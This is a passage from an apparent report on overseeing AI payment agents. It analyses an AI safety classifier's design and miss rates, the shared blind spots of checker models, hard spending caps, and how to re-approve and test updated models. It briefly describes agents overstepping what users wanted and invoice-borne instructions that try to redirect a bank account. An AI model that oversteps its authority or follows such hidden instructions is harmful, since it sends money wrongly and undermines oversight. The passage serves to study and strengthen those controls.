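The classifier is itself a Claude model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reconsiders the case with step-by-step reasoning, and that second judgement is final. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and in its tests the classifier did worse with them. The payment company could do something similar at no cost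 by hiding the agent's explanation from its second human reviewer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. Only blocked actions count towards these limits, so nobody is alerted when the classifier allows a serious mistake.

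Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look reduced that to 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A checker could make the same mistake with the duplicate invoice. The purchase order shows that the company agreed to pay Harrow $20,000, but a checker can easily overlook that it agreed to pay only once.

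#### Results from real use

Evidence from real sessions, as well as the experiment with 1,053 testers, supports auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

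This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the users had real work to lose. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the relevant comparison is across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher overall rate, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions behind the percentages.

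Users also chose their own mode. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the work was delicate, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whoever did the reviewing. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use for training and analysis, and the grader was a model run by the company that sells the product. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that auto mode did no obvious damage compared with the way people actually use permission prompts, but not that it cut serious harm by more than half.

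The figures above also provide little evidence about a person who reads carefully. They cover only Claude Code, although Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand still applies, and a payment run deserves the same caution. Auto mode can let so much through unchecked partly because programmers can often restore an old version of a file, which nobody can do with an email or a bank transfer.

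### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

An automated reviewer may run on the same model as the agent, or on a closely related one. If the agent misreads a smudged 1 on a scanned invoice as a 7, a second copy of the model may well misread it too, and report that the payment matches the invoice.

Suppose a checker stops 83% of wrong payments when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. It would then stop about 41 of the company's 50. If half of the 50 came from misreadings that the checker repeats, it would stop about 21 and let 29 through. The company could not see this from the checker's record on errors made by people or by another model.

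Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Response to Consultation*, its reply to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, AI Standards Lab raised correlated errors as a risk of relying on common models and argued that the danger goes beyond dependence on a few suppliers.

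A second check is more useful when it works differently from the first. The Financial Stability Board says of AI testing that comparing a system with another model helps most when the other model uses different data or methods. The best second check for duplicate payments may be a database query for earlier payments to the same supplier against the same order. The query can't read a contract, but it isn't affected by fatigue and is unlikely to repeat the agent's misreading of an invoice.

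The company can measure how much the errors caught by the clerks and the automated checker overlap by giving both the same 50 seeded errors. If each catches 30 and together they catch 45, it is worth using both, but if together they catch only 32, one of them is nearly redundant. Some of the seeded errors should be mistakes the agent has made, because the checker may easily catch the ones an auditor invents.

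### Limits that need no reviewer

Hsu and colleagues list many controls that work whether or not anyone is paying attention, including caps on the value, number and frequency of transactions, limits on how long an agent may run and how much it may spend, and credentials that expire.

A cap doesn't help if it limits the wrong quantity, like the $25,000 limit that all fifty wrong payments fall below. A daily limit can prevent very large losses. If the company normally pays out no more than $3 million a day and the software stops the agent at $3.5 million, an agent that starts paying every invoice repeatedly can't lose more than $3.5 million before somebody looks. But the usual two or three wrong payments a day, worth about $50,000, are too small to push the total over the limit. To stop duplicates, the company can cap the total it pays against each purchase order at the value of the order,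 much as a single-use mandate does.

The table compares this cap with two kinds of delay. It assumes that ten of the fifty wrong payments are duplicates and that another ten follow a change in the supplier's bank details.

| Limit | Payments held | Monthly cost | Wrong payments stopped | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each purchase order | 110 | $440 | 10 | $200,000 |
| One-day hold and a phone call after a change of bank details | 200 | $2,400 | 8 | $160,000 |
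| One-day hold on every payment, with an overnight comparison against suppliers' statements | 10,000 | $20,000 | 5 | $100,000 |

The cap costs $4 for each of the ten duplicates and a hundred sound payments that exceed their order, for example because of freight charges. A phone call takes ten minutes and costs $10, plus $2 for the delay. We can only guess how many errors the calls and the overnight comparison would find, but the guess would have to be badly wrong to change the decision. Holding every payment covers its cost if it stops one wrong payment a month.

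If the three limits catch different errors, they stop 23 of the 50 wrong payments, or 46%, which is the bottom of the clerks' range in the seeded test. The company can't add these 23 to the clerks' catches, because the clerks may have been catching some of the same duplicates. The wrong payments that remain are also likely to be harder to catch, so the company should measure the clerks' catch rate again after it introduces the limits.

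A delay catches errors only if someone or something uses the time to check. If the company holds payments for a day without comparing them with anything, it pays $20,000 a month to send the same wrong payments later. Holding an email in the outbox for ten minutes is useful if a program checks the recipient's address during that time, or if the employee who approved the message tends to reconsider.

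Some agents can also place holds on other people's money, by blocking a card or withholding a payment that looks suspicious. The company can lift a hold in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm to a supplier who couldn't pay wages on Friday. Each hold needs a short time limit and a named person who has to make a decision before it expires.

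## Which changes end an approval

The head of accounts payable approved an agent with a particular model, a handful of tools and a cap on each purchase order. The cap stops duplicates only while it is switched on, and an administrator can switch it off in a minute. If the model, the tools or the cap changes, her approval may be for a system the company no longer runs. Below, "approval" means approval of a deployment unless stated otherwise.

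### What the signature covers

The payment company's approval has the seven entries in the table below. When several agents work together, Hsu and colleagues also record who may delegate what to whom and how credentials pass between the agents. The signer based a belief about the system on each entry, and a change can make that belief false even though the signed document stays the same.

| Entry | What changes at the payment company | Statement that is no longer true |
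|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The vendor retires the old version and sends requests to its successor | "We tested the model that is now running" |
| Prompts and policies | Someone adds "pay early where the supplier offers a discount" | "The agent pays on the due date" |
| Tools | A developer adds a tool that edits the supplier file | "The agent can't change a bank account number" |
| Credentials | IT renews the agent's login from a template that also permits releasing payments | "No payment leaves without a person's approval" |
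| Environment | The company buys a subsidiary that keeps its own ledger | "Clerks see every payment to a supplier" |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable takes another job | "The person who signed can stop the agent" |
| Use | The sales team starts paying customer refunds with it | "The agent pays only against purchase orders" |

Most of the people making these changes wouldn't think they were changing the agent. The IT administrator is renewing a login, and the developer is saving the clerks some typing. Some changes don't involve the software. If two of the four clerks leave, the catch rate that the head of accounts payable accepted in writing no longer applies to the review.

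Suppose each of the seven entries has a 5% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is 30% within a month and 99% within a year. A company that reviews an approval once a year will almost always find at least one entry out of date.

### Four rules for approving again

If every corrected typo needed a fresh approval, people would start approving changes without checking them, just as they would if every payment were held. The company needs a rule for which changes require a new approval, and four are worth comparing. Hsu and colleagues propose one for financial firms' agents in their Agent Reliability Profile. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has one for trading algorithms. The FDA lets medical device makers agree a "predetermined change control plan" with it, and the EU AI Act has a test of "substantial modification" for high-risk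 systems.

| Rule | What triggers a fresh decision | Who decides | Evidence required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | A change on the invalidation list, or the expiry date | The owner and issuer, who sign a new Profile | Documents, the firm's own tests or an independent assessor's, depending on the level | Changes that nobody detects |
| Regulation 2017/589 | Deployment or "substantial update" | A person whom senior management designates | Tests under the firm's own written method | No definition of "substantial" |
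| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan | The FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each change within it | Results that meet criteria fixed in advance | Changes that nobody foresaw |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Usually the provider | A new conformity assessment | The provider judges its own change |

#### Invalidation lists and expiry dates

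The invalidation list in a Profile includes changes to models, uses, actions and controls, as well as a new owner and new paths by which one agent can delegate to another. The list is machine-readable, so software can compare it with the running system. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose agent handles payment exceptions. The vendor ships a new model version, the change matches an entry on the list, and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The bank's governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

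Approvals are harder to manage when many agents share a platform. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own Profile, and a material change to the platform would void that Profile and every agent Profile that relies on it. To avoid retesting thousands of agents after each update, the platform has to track which agents depend on which components.

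The entry for model or software changes "that can alter tested behavior" is difficult to apply because almost any new sentence in a language model's prompt can do that. A strict reading covers every edit, while a looser one requires somebody to know whether an edit alters behaviour before anyone has tested it. Hsu and colleagues want to distinguish changes that void a Profile from those that need partial retesting and those with no effect, but they don't specify which changes belong in each group. A company could handle this by running a short automated test after every edit and a full one when the short test fails or when the agent gains new powers.

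An expiry date deals with changes that the list missed. Suppose a prompt edit doubles the agent's wrong payments to 100 a month, the clerks stop 60% of them, and nobody connects the losses with the edit until the approval comes up for renewal. The edit costs an extra $400,000 a month. On average it runs for half the approval period, so it costs $200,000 if approvals last a month and $2.4 million if they last a year. Hsu and colleagues use one month in their examples. They also raise the option of reversing the presumption, so that a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone reasserts it or revalidates it with fresh information. Either way, renewal helps only if somebody compares the running system with the approved one.

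#### A designated person for each substantial update

Article 5 of the 2017 regulation already requires a person designated by a trading firm's senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of any algorithm that leads to orders being executed. The firm needs a written method for developing and testing the algorithm, and the method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms test in an environment separate from live trading. Before deployment, they also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the venues it uses.

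For every material change to the trading software, the firm records when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An investigator can therefore trace each change to specific people. A payment company could keep the same records with very little effort.

But the regulation leaves "substantial update" undefined, and firms have a reason to call an update minor when testing would delay a profitable strategy. Small updates can also add up. Ten edits that each make an agent slightly more likely to pay may never trigger an authorisation, even though the same edits made together would. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last approved version instead of the one just before it.

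#### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's plans work like a standing rule for changes. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve them, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

A manufacturer of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional types of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it finds only 93%, the plan doesn't permit its release. The plan also wouldn't cover using the software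 to detect tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

The advantage of approving changes in advance is that someone sets the criteria before seeing the results, when there is no finished product to defend. At the payment company, the head of accounts payable could approve in advance any new version of the same vendor's model that passes named tests, provided that the tools, credentials and payment limits stay the same. But unlike a manufacturer retraining its own software, she couldn't describe what the vendor will change. Her plan would have to rely almost entirely on tests, and a new version may fail in a way that none of them was designed to find.

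#### When a modified system counts as new

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements and the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment. The provider must then assess the system again. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications, which is close to the FDA's approach. For credit scoring, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the planned changes.

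A lender can become a provider in law without noticing, by buying a credit-scoring system and substantially modifying it, perhaps by feeding it a new source of data. The lender then takes on the provider's duties. The transitional rules also give lenders a reason to leave old systems alone, because a system already in use when the high-risk duties begin generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The payment agent isn't high-risk under the Act, so the test doesn't apply to it.

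A system can also get worse without being modified. For example, a credit model may become less accurate if a recession changes who applies for loans. The Act addresses this through monitoring duties instead of a new assessment.

The four rules differ on what happens when a vendor replaces the model inside an agent. The Profile ordinarily lapses. A trading firm has to decide whether the replacement is substantial. Under an FDA-style plan, the approval continues if the plan covers the replacement and the tests succeed. Under the AI Act, it continues unless the replacement was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose. For an agent that moves money, the Profile's presumption is the safest, because the company has to show that the new model is acceptable before relying on the old signature. The company can then use an FDA-style plan to avoid a meeting for each routine update.

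### What American banks have to do

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on changing a bank's models. It advised banks to validate material changes and to review each model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance sets no fixed interval for reviews. The timing and depth of validation depend on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. A bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis and review its controls.

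This guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an agent that reads the score and drafts the loan offer. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for whatever the guidance omits.

The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

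Supervisors have meanwhile kept asking about agents. In June, the Reuters story *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, published by CNA, reported that examiners were asking banks about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations. By October, they were also asking how banks limit and approve agents' actions and whether banks can audit an agent's decisions, according to another Reuters story, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), published by Khaleej Times. Both stories relied on unnamed sources.

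The most relevant document since April is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC published it on 4 November, and its title is the term that federal agencies now use for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications can alter its behaviour. Steptoe also says that new authority, such as permission to execute transactions, can change an agent's risk even when the model stays the same.

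According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the framework also raises the question of whether vendors must warn banks before they materially change a model. Without a warning, a bank may not know there is a change to approve. In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli points out that a vendor can switch models under a contract that predates the new features. The firm recommends notice clauses and a procedure for approving material changes to AI tools already in use.

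The framework shows banks what an examiner may ask, though it creates no new requirements and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A bank that can't say which version of an agent it approved, or what has changed since, would struggle to show that its controls work.

The agencies have other work under way. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on vendors that would give more weight to each bank's own risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised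 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They have since extended the comment period. If the proposal takes effect, each bank will have more freedom to decide how closely it monitors a vendor's changes.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight servers was running old code. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in its October 2013 order against the firm.

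To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight had to update SMARS, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

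In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers already had their shares.

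In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, losing roughly $170,000 a second. While this was happening, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which let incoming orders activate Power Peg there too. Returning to an earlier version is also a change, and this one brought back a system that nobody had approved for the orders it was now receiving.

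Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

A signature on the planned update would not have helped, because the plan already covered all eight servers. Someone had to compare the code running on each server with the code Knight meant to run. A second technician could have done this in a few minutes, or a script in seconds. Knight also lacked an adequate check comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which would have caught the problem whatever its cause. A payment company that runs its agent on several servers can make the same mistake by updating a prompt on only some of them.

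The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight's 2012 certification did not do this, and fined the firm $12 million for this and other violations, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Even a flawless annual certificate would have been poor evidence about the eighth server. A chief executive who signs in March can't vouch for code that a technician installs in July, unless the firm's controls include a check on every installation.

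### Do approval boards prevent failures?

Many companies have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the development team who approve changes before release. Sending changes to such a board is a common response to a failure like Knight's. A board can be useful because its members may know that another team is changing the same database that weekend, and they have less invested in the release date. A board might also have asked why Knight was reusing an old setting while the code behind it was still there.

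*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, presents the best-known evidence against approval boards, drawn from more than 23,000 survey responses over four years. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams that relied on review by a colleague, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Where only high-risk changes needed approval, the researchers found no link with performance.

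Delay can make a system less safe. Suppose the payment company finds a fix for a prompt that causes ten duplicates a month, of which the clerks miss four. Waiting a week for the board costs about $20,000. Teams that face a fortnightly meeting also tend to save up changes and release them together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

However, the survey can't show that boards are useless. Respondents reported on their own teams, and the researchers recruited many of them through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on. More seriously, companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. Suppose 30% of changes at a fragile company would fail without a board and 20% fail with one, while 20% fail at a sturdier company that has no board. The two companies would report the same failure rate, although the board prevented a third of the failures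 at the fragile one.

The failure measure is also a poor fit for agents. It counts changes that degrade a service and need fixing, so Knight's update would count as one failed change, the same as a broken button. A prompt edit that causes an agent to make duplicate payments may not count as a failure, since every payment goes through and the software produces no error. The OCC's framework raises the same concern about systems that run normally in technical terms while doing harm. Most teams in the survey could restore an old version, but that doesn't recover a payment.

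Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend review by a colleague combined with automated tests that reject bad changes. Knight's case supports this approach more than it supports a board, because the firm lacked a second technician and a check on the servers. For the payment agent, the approach suits bug fixes and changes to wording. A new tool, broader credentials or a new use gives the agent powers that the head of accounts payable never accepted, so those changes should go back to her. They are rare enough that the delay does little harm.

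The team making a change shouldn't decide whether it is minor, because calling it minor lets them release it sooner. Software can classify most changes by comparing the running configuration with the approved one. If the list of tools or permissions has grown, the software suspends the approval, and the agent stops making payments until the approver signs again.

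## Testing an updated model before approving it again

Before the head of accounts payable signs off on a new model version, she needs to know whether it makes new kinds of mistakes, as well as whether it is better on average. A new version can avoid most of the old one's mistakes and still get some payments wrong that the old one got right, and her clerks have never seen those mistakes. Below, "approval" means approval of a deployment unless stated otherwise.

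### How an update reaches the customer

A company's software requests a vendor's model by name. Some names are aliases, which the vendor points to its newest release. According to the 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved an alias within a week of a release and recommended specific versions for production. A company that relies on an alias can therefore end up using a model it hasn't approved without changing its own software.

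A pinned version is a fixed release that the customer keeps using until the customer switches or the vendor retires it. A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. Anthropic's older pinned names end in a date, and the same name without the date is an alias. Names from the 4.6 generation onward have no date, but each is a pinned release, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after its dated version was retired and, if so, which model it would point to. OpenAI has scheduled both to end on 11 December 2026.

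Pinning a model version keeps its weights, the numbers that training produced, the same, but the provider can still change the system that serves the model. Anthropic says changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, even though the model's name stays the same. Recording the model version, as FINRA suggests, won't reveal such a change.

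Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a very short prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. They found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the result is stronger evidence about firms that host other developers' models than about Anthropic or OpenAI. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of further training, but it doesn't show whether the change would affect a payment. Many providers also withhold the probabilities the test needs.

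### How long a pinned version lasts

| Vendor and kind of model | Notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days | Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
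| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 releases, which look like generally available models, and its schedule doesn't explain the shorter period. A company shouldn't count on the full six months' notice.

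The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own dates. Resellers can give less notice. For example, DigitalOcean, a cloud company, sends its first warning 14 days before retirement. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so an agent that hasn't been switched to another model stops working.

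Anthropic says it has deprecated most models around a year after release. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, from September 2025 to November 2026. The payment company will therefore have to approve a new model roughly once a year.

### Evidence that updates change behaviour

The best-known comparison of model versions is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared GPT-4's March and June versions. From the March version to the June version, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

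Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the test measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Many of the programs failed only because the June version put formatting marks around them. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and the fall in accuracy was much smaller, from 84% to 51%. The criticism is right about ability, but a company's software that ran those programs as delivered would still have failed in June.

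Newer studies have found similar changes in behavior. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that version 3 of Anthropic's Claude Haiku kept all of the small tests that programmers write inside Python code, version 3.5 deleted them all, and version 4.5 kept them all again. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version answered in JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. Errors like these are easy to catch because the software that receives the output usually breaks.

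Wrong answers in the right format are harder to notice. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined six updates to open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. They counted regressions, which are cases the old version got right and the new version got wrong. On one set of 164 programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and five of the updates each caused regressions on 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% of the problems the old model could solve.

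These were small models without step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may not apply to the models a bank would use. Regressions also occurred on questions the old model had answered confidently. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but often little better than guessing on programming. A company that tests only its hard cases will therefore miss regressions among the easy ones.

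The rate also depends on how a company uses the model, so the payment company can't rely on a regression rate from somebody else's test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured regressions in software that grades search results. The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of only 2.3% with one grading method, but minor updates gave much less stable results with a second.

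### When the same version disagrees with itself

A model can also give different answers to the same question without any update, which makes regressions harder to count. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three financial tasks, running each combination of model, task and setting 16 times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero. Two small models produced identical text every time, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs.

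The two researchers concluded that financial firms should use small models for regulated work, but the evidence is thin. They tested only one model of the largest size, and they counted any difference in wording as an inconsistency. Getting identical output in all 16 runs is also compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 80.6%. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two models that did best. They acknowledge that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

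*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared agents' decisions and tool use instead of their exact wording. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same recorded decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

One case was a trade with a negative price. The recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but the agent called the tool for escalating the problem to a person only in the first. The agent may not have chosen "quarantine" every time, because the test software also recorded that label whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer. In the running example, two runs might both propose paying Harrow $20,000 even if the agent opened the payment history in only one of them. A test that compares only the proposals would miss the difference.

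The old and updated versions need the same number of runs, because agreement becomes less likely as runs are added. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%.

Khatchadourian and Franco recommend a temperature of zero for every financial system in production, but companies can't always follow this advice. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and that version rejects any request that includes it.

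### Counting regressions

Suppose the company runs both versions on the same 1,000 stored cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 5% of the cases and broke 2%, or 20 cases. Someone should read all 20, because the count doesn't show how serious the errors are. This takes about an hour at three minutes each. Wrong bank accounts in all 20 would be a reason to refuse the update, whereas clumsy sentences in emails to suppliers would only be a nuisance.

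Some of the 20 may be due to chance. If the old version gets each of 100 borderline cases right half the time, two runs of it would show about 25 apparent regressions and 25 apparent fixes. The company should first run the old version against itself, then rerun each case that appears to have regressed several times before blaming the update. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the vendor had silently changed its infrastructure, though ordinary randomness could explain a single failure equally well.

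A small test can't show which version is better. With 100 cases, the same rates would give five fixes and two regressions. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, includes a quicker measure. It is the share of cases where the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from paying to asking a person. The company can then inspect those cases, though a change isn't necessarily bad. The measure doesn't detect when both versions propose a payment but to different accounts, so the company still has to compare the details.

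*RADE* pairs a permanent set of cases with a fresh one. The permanent set makes versions comparable, but the team will gradually tune its prompts to those cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes filling the permanent set with core tasks and earlier failures, and rerunning it automatically after any change to the model or prompts, or a major change to the documents. The company should keep the cases in its own files because vendors can withdraw their evaluation tools, as OpenAI scheduled for its own on 30 November 2026.

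Some failures should block the update even if the average score is good. Hsu and colleagues call the minimum requirements floors, and they do not issue a Profile to an agent that fails a safety floor, even if it does well overall. For the payment agent, one floor could be that it never proposes changing a bank account because of an instruction hidden in an invoice.

### How many cases a claim needs

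If each case has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent cases all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the company needs enough successes to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about

*n* = 3 / *p*

cases without a failure. At an error rate of 1%, for example, 300 cases would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. A single failure raises the number needed by more than half.

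| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Error rate below 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The payment company's agent already gets only 0.5% of payments wrong, so 300 cases without an error are weak evidence that a new version is better. An agent with the same error rate would pass that test 22% of the time. Duplicate payments are rarer. If they make up ten of the fifty monthly errors, their rate is 0.1%, and showing that the new version makes fewer of them takes 3,000 cases without a duplicate. At three minutes each, checking those cases takes 150 hours and costs $9,000, less than half the cost of one wrong payment.

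A strict test also rejects some good agents. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time. An agent would need a true error rate of about 0.023% to have an even chance of passing. The company should therefore decide before the test how many failures it will accept, and should not keep extending the test until the result looks acceptable.

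The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred invoices from one supplier, all in the same layout, may amount to little more than one case. A set of difficult invoices is good for finding regressions but doesn't measure the error rate in an ordinary month, so the company also needs a random sample of recent payments.

### From test to full release

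Stored cases can't include next month's invoices, so the company should introduce the new version in stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who signs | What the signer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Both versions handle the same stored cases | A tester from outside the team that wants the update | Every regression, its likely cost and the result for each floor |
| Parallel run | Both versions handle each day's invoices, but only the old one's proposals reach the clerks | The finance manager | Every disagreement, and which version was right |
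| Limited release | The new version handles 5% of payments | The head of accounts payable | Both earlier reports, any doubts the testers had, and proof that rollback works |
| Full release | The new version handles all payments | The head of accounts payable | Errors found so far and a new catch rate |
| Monitoring | Staff track errors, complaints and a few fixed test cases | The finance manager, every week | Changes since the release |
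| Rollback | The old version takes over again | The manager on duty, who tells the head of accounts payable afterwards | The alarm, and payments already sent |

In the parallel run, the new version must have no credentials to pay or send anything. If the two versions disagree on 3% of the company's 500 daily payments, the finance manager has 15 to examine each day. She should judge them without knowing which version proposed what. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, like the 50 in the earlier table.

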